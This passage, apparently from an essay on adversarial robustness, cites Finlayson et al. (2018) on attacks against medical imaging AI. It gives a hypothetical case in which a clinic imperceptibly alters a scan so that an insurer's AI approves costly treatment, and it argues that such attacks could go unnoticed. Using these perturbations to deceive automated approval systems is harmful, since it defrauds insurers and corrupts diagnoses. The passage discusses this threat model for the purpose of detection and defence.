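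*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson et al., 2018) argues that the money at stake in healthcare makes fraud a plausible motive for attacks. For example, a clinic could alter a scan so that an insurer's AI approved an expensive treatment. Detection would suit this case well because the insurer could easily refuse the scan and ask for another.

The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A change of 1/255 per pixel is practically invisible, and the wrong diagnosis it causes would look like an ordinary AI mistake.
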